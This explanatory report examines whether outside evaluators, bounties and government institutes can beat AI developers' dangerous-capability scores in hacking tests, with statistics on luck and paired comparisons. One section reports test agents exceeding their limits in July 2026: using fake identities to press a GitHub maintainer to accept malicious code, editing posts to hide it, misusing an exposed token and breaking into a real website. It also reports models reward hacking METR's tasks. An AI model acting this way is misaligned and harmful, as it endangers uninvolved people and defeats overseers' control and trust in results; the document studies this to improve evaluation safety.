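| Palisade, React&Plan | 14 | 66 | 2 | 3,199 |
| Palisade, Aider | – | – | 3 | 2,953 |

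The headline result is that the best agent ranked in the top 5% of the first contest and the top 10% of the second. These percentages count every team that registered, 403 in the first and 8,129 in the second. Many registered teams never solved anything. Among those that solved at least one challenge, the best agent was in the top 13% and the top 21%. (Strictly, 859th of 8,129 is just outside the top 10%.)

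The paper's figures changed between versions, and those used here come from the latest, dated May 25, 2025. Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) reports that five of eight AI teams solved 19 challenges each, while Petrov and Volkov report that four of seven agents did.

Small differences in rank mean little, because teams with equal scores are ordered by speed. Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) reports that the company entered Claude in the first contest and finished 30th with 19 challenges solved, the same result as the agent called FCT. The researcher in charge started Claude 32 minutes late, and Anthropic calculated that it would have placed 22nd if it had started on time.

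Four agents each solved 19 challenges, which Petrov and Volkov take as a sign of the power of crowdsourcing. But one of the four was Palisade's own, an off-the-shelf copy of Anthropic's Claude Code software with a prompt for CTF challenges. It did as well as CAI, which took its makers about 500 hours, and Imperturbable, which took 17 hours. The challenges were too easy to show how much the extra work improved the agents.

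The Cyber Apocalypse contest is better evidence for crowdsourcing. CAI solved 20 challenges, while Palisade's best agent solved only five because Palisade hadn't designed its harness to interact with external machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required. If Palisade had been the only evaluator, it would have badly underestimated what agents could do there.

The contests show that an open invitation can attract several strong harnesses, some from people the organiser had never contacted. The support for score-beating bounties is indirect, though, because neither contest was an attempt to beat a developer's reported score. Neither held the model or the budget fixed, so nobody can say how much of CAI's lead came from its harness. Petrov and Volkov also cite Project Naptime and Palisade's InterCode-CTF result as cases where later work revealed much more ability, but single teams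 did that work without a public prize.

Because the agents failed most of the Cyber Apocalypse challenges, Palisade could also estimate a time horizon like METR's, at a 50% success rate. Hack The Box had recorded how long participants took between opening a challenge and submitting its flag. Palisade compared these times with the agents' successes and failures and estimated a horizon of about one hour of a median participant's effort. The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* gives 78 minutes, based on the top 1% of human teams. The times are only a rough measure of effort, because they include hours spent sleeping or working on other challenges, and the data leave out everyone who never found the flag. Models have improved a lot since then, and AISI recently estimated a horizon of 14 hours at a stricter 80% success rate.

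### The UK institute's bounty

The UK institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, opened a bounty in late 2024 that paid for tests and agent harnesses instead of scores. It wanted new tests of whether models could act autonomously in risky ways, such as copying themselves across the internet. It also offered to buy or license harnesses that improved agents' planning and coding, so that it would not underestimate the models it tested.

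Applicants first submitted only a design for AISI's technical staff to review, so entering took little work. The blog post *Getting started with model evaluations* (2024) describes a newcomer who heard of the programme two days before the deadline, had little experience with the recommended software, and eventually realised that the first stage required an idea but no code. Applicants whose test designs passed received £2,000 for computing and had until March 15, 2025 at the latest to build the test. AISI expected to pay £100–200 per hour of development, or £3,000 to £15,000 for a successful task, which implies 15 to 150 hours of work. Full payment depended on the finished test meeting AISI's criteria. The rules for tests, set out in *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* (Black, Arbeid and colleagues), required applicants to build them in Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software. Harnesses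 also had to work in Inspect so that AISI could run them itself.

AISI extended the first deadline by two weeks because more people were interested than it had expected. It does not appear to have published how many entries it accepted, what it paid for harnesses or whether any of them raised a model's score. A government notice on Contracts Finder (2025) records a £2.3 million contract with the company Smarter Society to administer a fund through which AISI sourced outside evaluations, from October 2024 to March 2025. The purpose and dates fit the bounty, but the notice doesn't mention it, and the £2.3 million is the value of the contract, not the total paid in prizes.

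### The luck of the best entry

A contest that rewards the highest score tends to exaggerate how much better the winner is than the developer. Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 30% of 40 hacking tasks, and 20 teams try to do better. None of their harnesses is better than the developer's, so each team would average 30% over many sets of similar tasks. On a single set of 40, each score has a standard error of √(0.30 × 0.70/40), or about 7 points. By luck alone, the winner will typically solve about 17 tasks, or 43%. The organiser could announce that the public had beaten the developer by 13 points, although nobody had found a better method.

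The size of the exaggeration depends on how many teams enter and how much they really differ. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for a similar problem, in which a system tries several changes to itself and keeps the one that scored best:

expected overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between teams, and κ is how many standard deviations above average the best score in the group usually is. For 20 entries, κ is about 1.87. If the teams are equally good, h² is zero and the overstatement is 7.2 × 1.87, or about 13 points. If their real abilities vary as much as their luck does, σ rises to about 10 points and h² is 0.5. The winner then scores about 19 points above the average, and about half of that lead is real.

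Entries that use the same model often fail on the same tasks, which makes their scores less independent and the exaggeration smaller. The organiser can't know in advance by how much, so it should run the winning harness once on held-out tasks. Luck on the first set doesn't carry over, so the winner's new score in the example would average 30%. The standard error would again be about 7 points with 40 new tasks, but below 4 with 160. If the organiser re-scored three equally good finalists on 40 new tasks and reported the best result, luck would again inflate the score, by about 6 points.

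Reporting a margin of error around the winner's original score doesn't correct the score's upward bias. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that the best result after tuning was consistently too high, and that a standard confidence interval was still centered on the inflated score.

If the organiser has no spare tasks, it can use the existing scores to estimate how much the winning score is exaggerated. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, repeatedly draw a smaller random sample of the tasks, find the entry that scores highest on it, and measure how far that score exceeds the entry's score on the full set. They scale the average excess to the full number of tasks and subtract it from the top score. They checked the method on existing benchmarks by ranking models on half the tasks and re-scoring them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error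 in the top score from 2.38 points to 0.73. On SWE-bench Verified, with 500 tasks and 173 entries, it lowered the leaders' score from 79.2% to 78.3%. That adjustment was larger than 7 of the 13 record-setting improvements on the benchmark in 2025.

Lengthening the test reduces the exaggeration slowly, in proportion to the square root of the number of tasks. Reducing it to 2 points in the 20-team example would take about 1,800 tasks, so re-scoring the winner takes much less work. Re-scoring also exposes harnesses that entrants have fitted too closely to the public tasks, which the statistical correction can't do.

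The organiser also has to limit how often each team may enter, since a team that submits ten variants gets ten chances at a lucky score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) studied this problem on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models, where some companies could test several versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points on the site's scale.

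### Objections to open bounties

**Dangerous tasks have to stay secret.** An organiser can publish a hacking puzzle, but a realistic test of whether a model can help make biological weapons might guide attackers. The organiser can publish harmless practice tasks and run the finished harnesses on secret ones, but entrants can't tune a harness for realistic tasks they never see. For biology, a small vetted team is probably a better choice than a public bounty.

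Hacking tasks can cause harm too. In July 2026 AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times, and in 10 of them an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. In an open contest, dozens of entrants would have to contain their own agents unless the organiser hosted every run on an isolated network.

**The public can't use the models that matter most**, which are usually unreleased models and helpful-only versions. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* notes that the configurations of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol that AISI used in its July tests were not commercially available. A bounty can target released models, but then the results come only after release.

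Buying harnesses avoids part of this problem, because entrants can develop a harness on a public model and the organiser can run it on the restricted one, as AISI's programme would have allowed. The score may still be too low, because a harness that suits one model can hamper another, as Mavrin found with gpt-oss. The organiser would therefore need its own engineers to adapt the best entries.

**The prizes are too small for skilled people.** Palisade invited nine companies that build AI hacking tools, expecting them to want the publicity. None took part, and most didn't reply. If CAI's team had won the whole $7,500, it would have earned $15 an hour for its 500 hours of work. At AISI's rates, the same work would have been worth £50,000 to £100,000.

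Larger rewards seem to attract better people. In July 2024 Google raised the top reward in its main bug-bounty programme from $31,337 to $101,010. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, found that reports of exceptional quality then rose from 1.5 a month to 4.7. The number of newcomers hardly changed, but a few of them were unusually productive, and experienced researchers moved towards the most valuable bugs. Other events may explain part of the rise. An elicitation bounty needs the same few people, because only the best harness matters, so it has to compete with the $101,010 they might earn from Google for one bug. If the prize is too small to attract them, nobody can conclude much if it goes unclaimed.

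Other AI contests have offered prizes on that scale. OpenAI offered $500,000 for a red-teaming challenge on gpt-oss-20b, according to Infosecurity Magazine. In a short set of notes, Breslav (2023) suggested making the bounty proportional to the cost of training the model.

**Better harnesses help attackers.** Alias Robotics describes its CAI system as open in *CAI* (2025), so criminals can use it too. A bounty could pay people to build and publish more such tools. The organiser can reduce the risk by buying exclusive rights to the best entries and publishing only the scores, but then outsiders can't check how the winner got its score, and entrants who want a reputation may prefer to publish. AISI has called for evaluators to share elicitation methods through common tools and venues for exchanging results responsibly. For a hacking bounty, the organiser could show the winning harness to other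 evaluators and the model's developer some months before anyone publishes it, giving the developer time to add safeguards.

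## Attempts by government institutes and contracted evaluators

Government institutes and contracted evaluators are the outsiders best placed to beat a developer's score, because they often get both unreleased models and models with their safeguards off, which the organiser of an open bounty can rarely offer. But they have seldom tried to beat one. Most run their own tests and compare the new model with older ones, which shows how dangerous a model may be but not whether the developer's score was too low.

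No government institute or contracted evaluator appears to have published a controlled attempt to beat a developer's dangerous-capability score on the developer's own test. The closest case is METR's higher RE-Bench score for one of Anthropic's models, but the comparison was not controlled. The clearest examples of outsiders beating a published score, such as Project Naptime's reruns of Meta's tests, came from researchers using publicly available models.

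### Who tests, and on what terms

The UK government launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* set out a plan to assess new models before and after deployment. In its first year, the institute focused on models likely to match or surpass the best available. AISI argued that a state body, unlike private evaluators, can build national-security expertise into its tests.

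Testing a closed model before release, or with its filters off, requires the developer's cooperation. AISI also tests open-weight models, which it can do without permission. In 2026 it estimated that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A government can use this estimate to guess how soon a dangerous ability will spread beyond the companies that can restrict it, but the estimate doesn't test any developer's score.

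Companies cooperate with AISI voluntarily. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to make them share their models. In late September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that AISI would not get the two companies' new models to test, and said that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time within a month. OpenAI did not stop cooperating altogether, since by December AISI was publishing results for GPT-6.2 Astra with its hacking safeguards disabled. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI offers its expertise to an industry-wide effort on standards and says it is not seeking to impose requirements.

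The American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). AISI's post on best practice mentions a Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which seems to be the same body under a newer name. CAISI's tests are also voluntary. When it announced new agreements to evaluate models, Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was unclear which testing standards it would use. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Unless CAISI publishes its methods, outsiders cannot tell how hard it tries to bring out those abilities.

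Among the private groups, METR estimates time horizons for models from several developers and reviews developers' methods and reasoning, as it did for gpt-oss. Irregular runs hacking tests for developers, including OpenAI. The two institutes and both private groups mostly choose their own tasks, so their results are rarely comparable with the developers' own.

### The joint tests of late 2024

In late 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested two models before release, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They published the Sonnet results on November 19, after its October 22 release, and the o1 results on December 18, after its December 5 release. OpenAI received the initial findings on o1 before releasing it.

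The o1 test is still a good example of what a government evaluation involves, although both models are long out of date. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe a simple harness. At each step, the software sends the model the task description, a list of tools and a record of everything so far. The model replies with a command, and the software runs it on an isolated machine and adds the output to the record. This repeats until the model solves the task or runs out of steps. The tools included a command line, a Python interpreter, a file editor and, for hacking tasks, Ghidra, which helps people read compiled programs.

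The institutes tuned this harness on a development set of tasks. The early version of o1 often made mistakes in calling tools and formatting its output, so staff changed the prompts and added simple ways to recover from errors. Some problems remained when they ran the full set of tests, so they returned to the development tasks to reduce them, then ran the full set again. This is close to what METR's guidelines ask for, except that staff had already seen how o1 failed on the final tasks before the second round of tuning, so those tasks were not strictly held out.

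For hacking, the American institute used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from four professional-level contests. Each model got ten tries per challenge, and each try ended after 100 messages with one tool call apiece. The British institute used 47 challenges, 32 of them written privately, and had experts rate their difficulty. Both reported pass@10 and compared o1 with the best of several earlier models:

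| Hacking test | o1, pass@10 (%) | Best earlier model, pass@10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (US institute) | 45 | 35 |
| UK tasks, "technical non-expert" level | 79 | 90 |
| UK tasks, "cybersecurity apprentice" level | 46 | 46 |

The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one of the earlier models, so in any of these comparisons that included it, it scored no higher than the figure in the right-hand column.

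o1 scored higher than the older models in the American result and level with or below them in the British results. Neither difference is strong evidence, because 45% and 35% of 40 tasks are only 18 and 14 tasks, and each score has a standard error of about eight percentage points.

On a single try, o1 solved 35% of the Cybench tasks on average. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, ten tries would have raised the score to about 99%. It actually solved 45% at least once in ten tries (pass@10), so it must have solved much the same tasks each time and never solved the others. More tries would probably have added little. Longer runs or better tools might have added more, but every run was limited to 100 messages.

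The institutes compared o1 with older models rather than with OpenAI's own results, so the test can't show whether OpenAI had failed to draw out o1's full capabilities. They warned that even the comparison between models was unreliable, because the harness might suit one model better than another and they gave every model the same number of tries and messages, although some cost much more to run.

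The evaluators also acknowledged that their elicitation was limited. Their error bars cover randomness in the runs and the choice of tasks, but not the effect of using a different harness. They spent far less on each task than it would cost to pay a person to do it, had the model for only a limited period, and expected users to discover techniques they had missed. They thought a longer test with more money and more harness designs would support clearer conclusions.

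The transcript review was stronger, and was done by a panel that few private evaluators could assemble. Specialists from the American institute, the National Security Agency and the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency read the transcripts and judged how realistic the tasks were and how well the models might do at real work.

### METR's score and Anthropic's

METR also tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, often called Claude 3.6 Sonnet. On part of RE-Bench, METR got a score of 0.51 from the model, while Anthropic got 0.21. A score of 0 matches the quality of the starting code, and 1 matches that of an expert's solution.

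Anthropic cautioned that the scores were not directly comparable and blamed differences in infrastructure. Several kinds of difference could produce such a gap, and each would mean something else:

| Possible cause of METR's higher score | What it would say about Anthropic's 0.21 |
|---|---|
| A better harness | Anthropic under-elicited the model |
| More time, computing power or tries | The score was right for a small budget, and its value depends on what budget is realistic |
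| A fault in Anthropic's servers or tools | The score was too low by accident |
| An easier selection of tasks | The two scores measure different things |
| A more generous way of combining runs | The two scores may describe the same performance |

The last cause, the rule for counting attempts, could account for the whole gap. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of scoring 0.7 on each run and otherwise scores 0. Its average is 0.21. If an evaluator makes four runs and reports the best, the expected score is 0.7 × (1 − 0.7⁴), or about 0.53, with the same model and harness. Nothing published shows that METR and Anthropic differed in this way, but the rule can matter this much: DeepMind's score rose from 0.15 to 0.72 only because it was recalculated for several attempts.

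If Anthropic's explanation is right and its infrastructure held the model back, 0.21 was an underestimate of what the model could do, even if nobody at Anthropic was careless. The score can be an accurate measure of the model's ability only if METR's tasks were easier than Anthropic's or its scoring was more generous.

The two organisations could have settled the question by running each harness on both organisations' machines, with the same tasks, budget and scoring. If the scores depended on the harness, Anthropic's elicitation was weak, and if they depended on the machines, something in its infrastructure was at fault. The answer would have affected a safety decision only if Anthropic's alarm threshold lay between the two organisations' scores.

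### Kimi K3

In July 2026 AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results on ExploitBench, the exploit-writing test that Kang and colleagues used. According to AISI's summary, K3 is worse at hacking than the leading American closed-weight models.

This ranking compares K3 with other companies' models, so it neither confirms nor challenges any score Moonshot reported. It also depends on the harness, which made a large difference to MiMo's score on the same benchmark. If the institutes used a harness that suits American models better, K3's true rank could be higher. AISI and CAISI called their assessment preliminary.

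Because ExploitBench is public, an institute could run it on a developer's model and compare the result with the developer's reported score. No institute could beat OpenAI's reported score for GPT-6 Astra, however, because it was 100%, according to Gooding in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

### Irregular's tests of Astra

Outside evaluators can also check a developer's overall rating of a model. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as "High" for hacking and Astra as "Critical". According to OpenAI, a model can reach Critical by finding unknown flaws, or by carrying out new kinds of attack from start to finish against hardened targets when given only a general goal.

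Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the two models on Irregular's own challenges:

| Type of challenge | GPT-6 Astra (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 100 | 94 |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 100 | 85 |
| Evasion | 52 | 51 |

Astra also solved a longer scenario that no OpenAI model had solved before. Irregular concluded that attackers using Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the abilities it saw were not enough to successfully attack fully hardened targets.

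Irregular's results alone make Astra look somewhat less dangerous than OpenAI's rating implies, probably because its tests could not show more. Astra solved everything in two of the three test sets, and OpenAI had its own tests and much more experience with the model. The case is evidence against the worry that developers always report too little, because OpenAI gave its own model a more alarming rating than its contractor's tests would have supported.

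### Zero Energy

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a harder test of the rating, using Zero Energy, AISI's most difficult cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks). In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company. Zero Energy has much stronger defences, and its designers did not deliberately build in a way through them.

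*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a range that represents a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security. The network has separately managed parts for corporate work, administration and research. Its defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators and software that monitors each machine for attacks.

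The models started on a machine stocked with hacking tools, with a connection to the network but no login for it. They had to recover the hash (a scrambled form that Windows stores) of the main administrator's password in the research part of the network. AISI gave them only this objective. They formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges.

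| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time (hours) | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports 12 runs of the newest model. The five hours in the title is well below the median, so it presumably refers to an unusually quick run. GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated infrastructure fault, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). If the newest model's true success rate were 78%, it would succeed in all 12 runs only about 5% of the time, so it is reliable on this range.

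The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens. AISI's usual 50-million-token limit for shorter hacking tasks would have ended at least half of the runs before they succeeded.

AISI listed many reasons for caution. It had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results don't describe what an ordinary user could do. No security staff or AI defenders were watching the network or responding to alarms. A Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no real users, no ageing equipment and none of the cloud services that most real organisations use.

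AISI intended the models to break into the outward-facing machines first, but a mistake in the router's settings let them disguise their connections as coming from inside the network. They could then directly reach the protected services and the servers that control logins. The runs therefore show that the models could take over a well-defended network from something like an inside position, but not how often they would have reached that position without the mistake. The range was still hard, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and never succeeded.

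These results fit OpenAI's ratings well. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High, failed every time, while the model it rated Critical attacked a hardened network when given only a goal. OpenAI had published no score on Zero Energy for AISI to beat, but if GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the range, its High rating would have looked too low. Evaluators can use their own tasks to challenge a developer's rating by finding an ability that the rating implies the model lacks. So far AISI has tested only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, but it expects to test other companies' models.

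AISI also said that a better harness, a bigger budget or a person steering the agent could improve the results. The two Astra models already succeeded in every completed run, so these changes could only make their attacks faster or cheaper, but the same changes could let GPT-5.6 Sol succeed where it had failed.

### When test agents attacked real people

Strong elicitation usually involves switching off a model's filters, giving it realistic tools and letting it work on a hard problem for a long time. In July 2026 those conditions led AISI's test agents to attack real people and organisations.

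According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one in 122 runs across seven models. It had asked for the developers' filters to be off and had connected the agents to the internet so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. On July 28 its security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. They stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour.

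AISI found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of a single sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent.

That agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent people files and messages meant to make them, or their AI coding tools, run harmful code. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it said that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided because people were vigilant.

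OpenAI (2026) gave its own account on August 4, a day after AISI told it about the incident. The agents' instructions named the networks they could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain how they could use the internet. GPT-5.6 Sol found a GitHub access token that another company's agent had exposed publicly, used it to look for a way into the range, and registered accounts with outside services. It also put a server carrying attack code on the public internet. The server didn't work, and OpenAI knew of no outside system that had contacted it.

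AISI thought the agents had acted this way to complete the task. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, because some agents went out of bounds even with correct instructions. AISI also admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

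In a separate incident, Irregular told OpenAI on July 29 that models in its hacking tests had reached the internet, although Irregular had meant to isolate them and had told them they had no connection. In one test, the target's made-up name happened to match a real web address. The model broke into the real site through a basic security flaw, apparently taking it for part of the exercise, and then found and used credentials to operate the site. When OpenAI published its account, Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's own data, and its audit was still under way.

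### What changed afterwards

AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests. The pause was still in force on September 1, when OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached Critical. AISI did other work on Astra in the meantime. On September 28 it reported that in simulations Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

Most testing resumed around the start of October. In AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute said it had made three changes with support from the NCSC:

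- **Internet access.** Evaluators now have to justify giving agents a connection, and finer controls limit what the agents can reach.
- **Monitoring.** A system watches the highest-risk tests as they run, so that staff can catch or block forbidden actions at the time. In July, AISI had relied on general security monitoring.
- **Test design.** Evaluators assume that an agent may go beyond its task and limit in advance what it could do. They also check that the intended solution works.

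On October 23, AISI (2026) published a further investigation into why Mythos 5 had ignored its limits, and Anthropic did a separate analysis. AISI had said in August that it intended to have METR review the incident independently, and AISI and METR were still agreeing on the scope.

OpenAI promised to review how it works with outside testers, including how it identifies high-risk tests, how it handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and what it expects from testers on isolation, passwords, monitoring and when to stop a run. It also planned to set clearer procedures for reporting incidents and to meet with national institutes, independent evaluators and other developers. Irregular paused the affected tests, added safeguards and began writing a paper on how to run hacking tests safely.

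## Judging a success: is the higher score real, and what does it show?

An outside team that reports a higher score than the developer's may have found something the developer missed, or it may have made a mistake. Readers can check the model version first, then the tasks and scorer, noise, reward hacking, contamination and budget. Checking in this order saves work. For example, if the two sides ran different tasks, there is no need to test whether a six-task lead is due to chance.

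### The same model and the same tasks

Two versions of a model can share a name but score differently. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card includes SecureBio's tests of an ordinary version dated July 13, 2025, and a helpful-only version dated July 26. On a test of knowledge about human pathogens, the ordinary version scored 53.7% and the helpful-only version 42.9%. A team that tested the ordinary version and compared its result with a developer's score for the helpful-only version would appear to have gained about 11 percentage points.

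Differences in settings or refusals can also change a score. OpenAI ran its dangerous-capability tests of GPT-5 at a higher verbosity (a setting for how much the model writes) than its customers could select, and warned that verbosity can change scores. AISI analysed 6,390 transcripts of hacking tests and found that one model had refused to engage in about 30% of its attempts. A team testing a helpful-only version of that model would probably get a higher score with the same harness. That gain would be real, but it wouldn't be evidence of a better harness.

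In a joint exercise across several countries, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that the choice of benchmark affected success rates more than anything else.

The main problem with a well-known claim about GPT-5 is that the scores being compared come from different tasks. According to OpenAI's system card, the model did about as well as the older o3 on capture-the-flag challenges and could not solve any of OpenAI's simulated networks unaided. A week after the launch, de Moor and Ziegler (2025) reported in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* that GPT-5 scored 79% on their company's internal benchmark. XBOW sells the system tested in the post, an automated tool for finding security flaws, so the post is also an advertisement.

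The 79% doesn't beat any score of OpenAI's, because XBOW used its own tasks. The post's own comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the harness either, because XBOW kept its platform and changed the model. Its earlier agent, which combined Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini models, had scored 55%. The higher score is decent evidence that GPT-5 was better than the older combination at XBOW's kind of work. The new agent also hacked nearly twice as many real targets in the same time, although XBOW's automatic checker had wrongly accepted some of GPT-5's findings for one type of flaw. To show that OpenAI had under-elicited GPT-5, XBOW would have had to run the model in its platform on OpenAI's challenges, or in a plain harness on XBOW's own tasks.

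De Moor and Ziegler say they are not disputing OpenAI's assessment, but they conclude that GPT-5 must have much more security expertise than OpenAI's tests brought out. They may be right, since the security company Pattern Labs, whose results appear in the same system card, found that GPT-5 solved several challenges that o3 had failed. But the model solved none of the four hard ones, and Pattern Labs concluded that it would give limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

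### Is the lead more than luck?

Suppose both sides ran the same version of a model once on the same 40 tasks. The developer's harness solved 12 and the outsiders' harness solved 18. The outsiders' harness solved eight tasks that the developer's had not, but missed two that the developer's had solved.

| | Outsiders solved | Outsiders failed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer solved | 10 | 2 |
| Developer failed | 8 | 20 |

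Because the tasks are the same, the right test compares the results task by task. The exact McNemar test does this using only the tasks on which the two sides differ. *The Regression Tax* (2026), which used it to measure whether written instructions help AI agents, explains that tasks both sides pass or both sides fail drop out. Here that leaves ten tasks. If the two harnesses were equally good, each of those ten would be as likely to favour one side as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as eight to two, in either direction, is

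p = 2 × (1 + 10 + 45) ÷ 1,024 ≈ 0.11

There are 1, 10 and 45 ways for the weaker side to win none, one or two of the ten tasks, and ten tosses have 1,024 possible outcomes. Two equally good harnesses would therefore produce a gap like this about one time in nine. By the usual standard of 0.05, the outsiders have not shown that their harness is better, even though they raised the score from 30% to 45%.

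That is a reason to collect more data, and the outsiders may well be right. If they had missed only one of the tasks the developer solved, instead of two, p would have been 0.04. With the same pattern across 80 tasks, 16 newly solved and four newly missed, p would have been about 0.01.

The test also treats each outcome as fixed, so it can't show how much a second run would differ. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026), a study of agents that fix software bugs, gives this as its reason for repeating its main comparison twice with one of its models. The difference between runs can be small. In *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025), which tests whether models can prove that software is correct, three runs of the same agent scored 41%, 39% and 39%. But that benchmark has 849 tasks, and a score on 40 tasks will usually vary more.

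A team that tried several harnesses also has to account for all its comparisons. *GameEngineBench* (2026) compared AI coding agents on 110 tasks. Claude Fable 5 solved 21 tasks that GPT-5.5 missed and missed eight that GPT-5.5 solved, a difference with a p-value of 0.024. After correction for the study's 55 pairwise comparisons, the p-value rose to 0.48, and the paper reported a tie. An outside team that reports the best of five harnesses needs a similar correction, or a fresh run on held-out tasks, as the winner of a bounty does.

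### When one solve is enough

The average matters less if the developer claimed that the model could not do a particular thing. Suppose the developer reports that the model never broke out of an isolated virtual machine, and outsiders get it to do so once. If the results on all other tasks stayed the same, the paired test would give a p-value of 1, because one task is no evidence about which harness is better on average. But the developer's claim about that task would still be wrong, however often the model failed at other tasks.

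OpenAI once raised one of its own scores by running more tries. ChatGPT agent had originally failed all 16 tries on a simulated network called Simple Privilege Escalation. When OpenAI ran 30 tries for the GPT-5 system card, the same system succeeded once. If its true success rate is one in 30, it would fail all 16 tries 58% of the time, so the original zero was not surprising. Other lists of unsolved tasks are based on fewer tries. *VeruSAGE-Bench* includes 37 tasks that none of nine setups could prove, but each setup ran only once, and the paper notes that a repeat might solve a few.

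A correct flag isn't enough to show that a solve is genuine. The team should run the exploit again on a clean copy of the target, preferably with someone from the developer watching, and read the whole transcript to see how the model found it. It should also rerun the model to learn how often it succeeds. Failing to repeat the solve doesn't show much on its own, since a model with a one-in-30 chance of success will fail 20 more tries in a row about half the time. If the exploit works and the transcript is clean, the model wrote the exploit, even if later runs fail.

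How much one solve matters depends on the task. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports low success rates on FrontierCyber, a set of very hard challenges, but each success meant the model had compromised a current, commonly used system, and an attacker needs only one such success. On a set of practice puzzles, one extra solve may make no practical difference, and it won't raise a score of 30% above an alarm level of 50%.

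### Did the model do the work?

An outside harness can increase reward hacking as well as real performance. It usually gives the model more tools and time, which also give it more chances to find a flaw in the test. METR (2026) thinks that a harness's prompts and the wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats. A prompt that tells the model never to give up could therefore lead it to cheat more often, as well as to solve more tasks.

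Reward hacking can greatly inflate a result. In its playbook, OpenAI describes METR's test of GPT-5.4, which on a first pass would have given a time horizon of about 13 hours at a 50% success rate. Human reviewers found that some of the successes came from reward hacking. When METR counted only the genuine ones, the estimate fell to about six hours.

GPT-5.6 Sol was worse. METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate then depended almost entirely on how METR treated those runs:

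| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR considered none of these numbers a robust measurement. It relied partly on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

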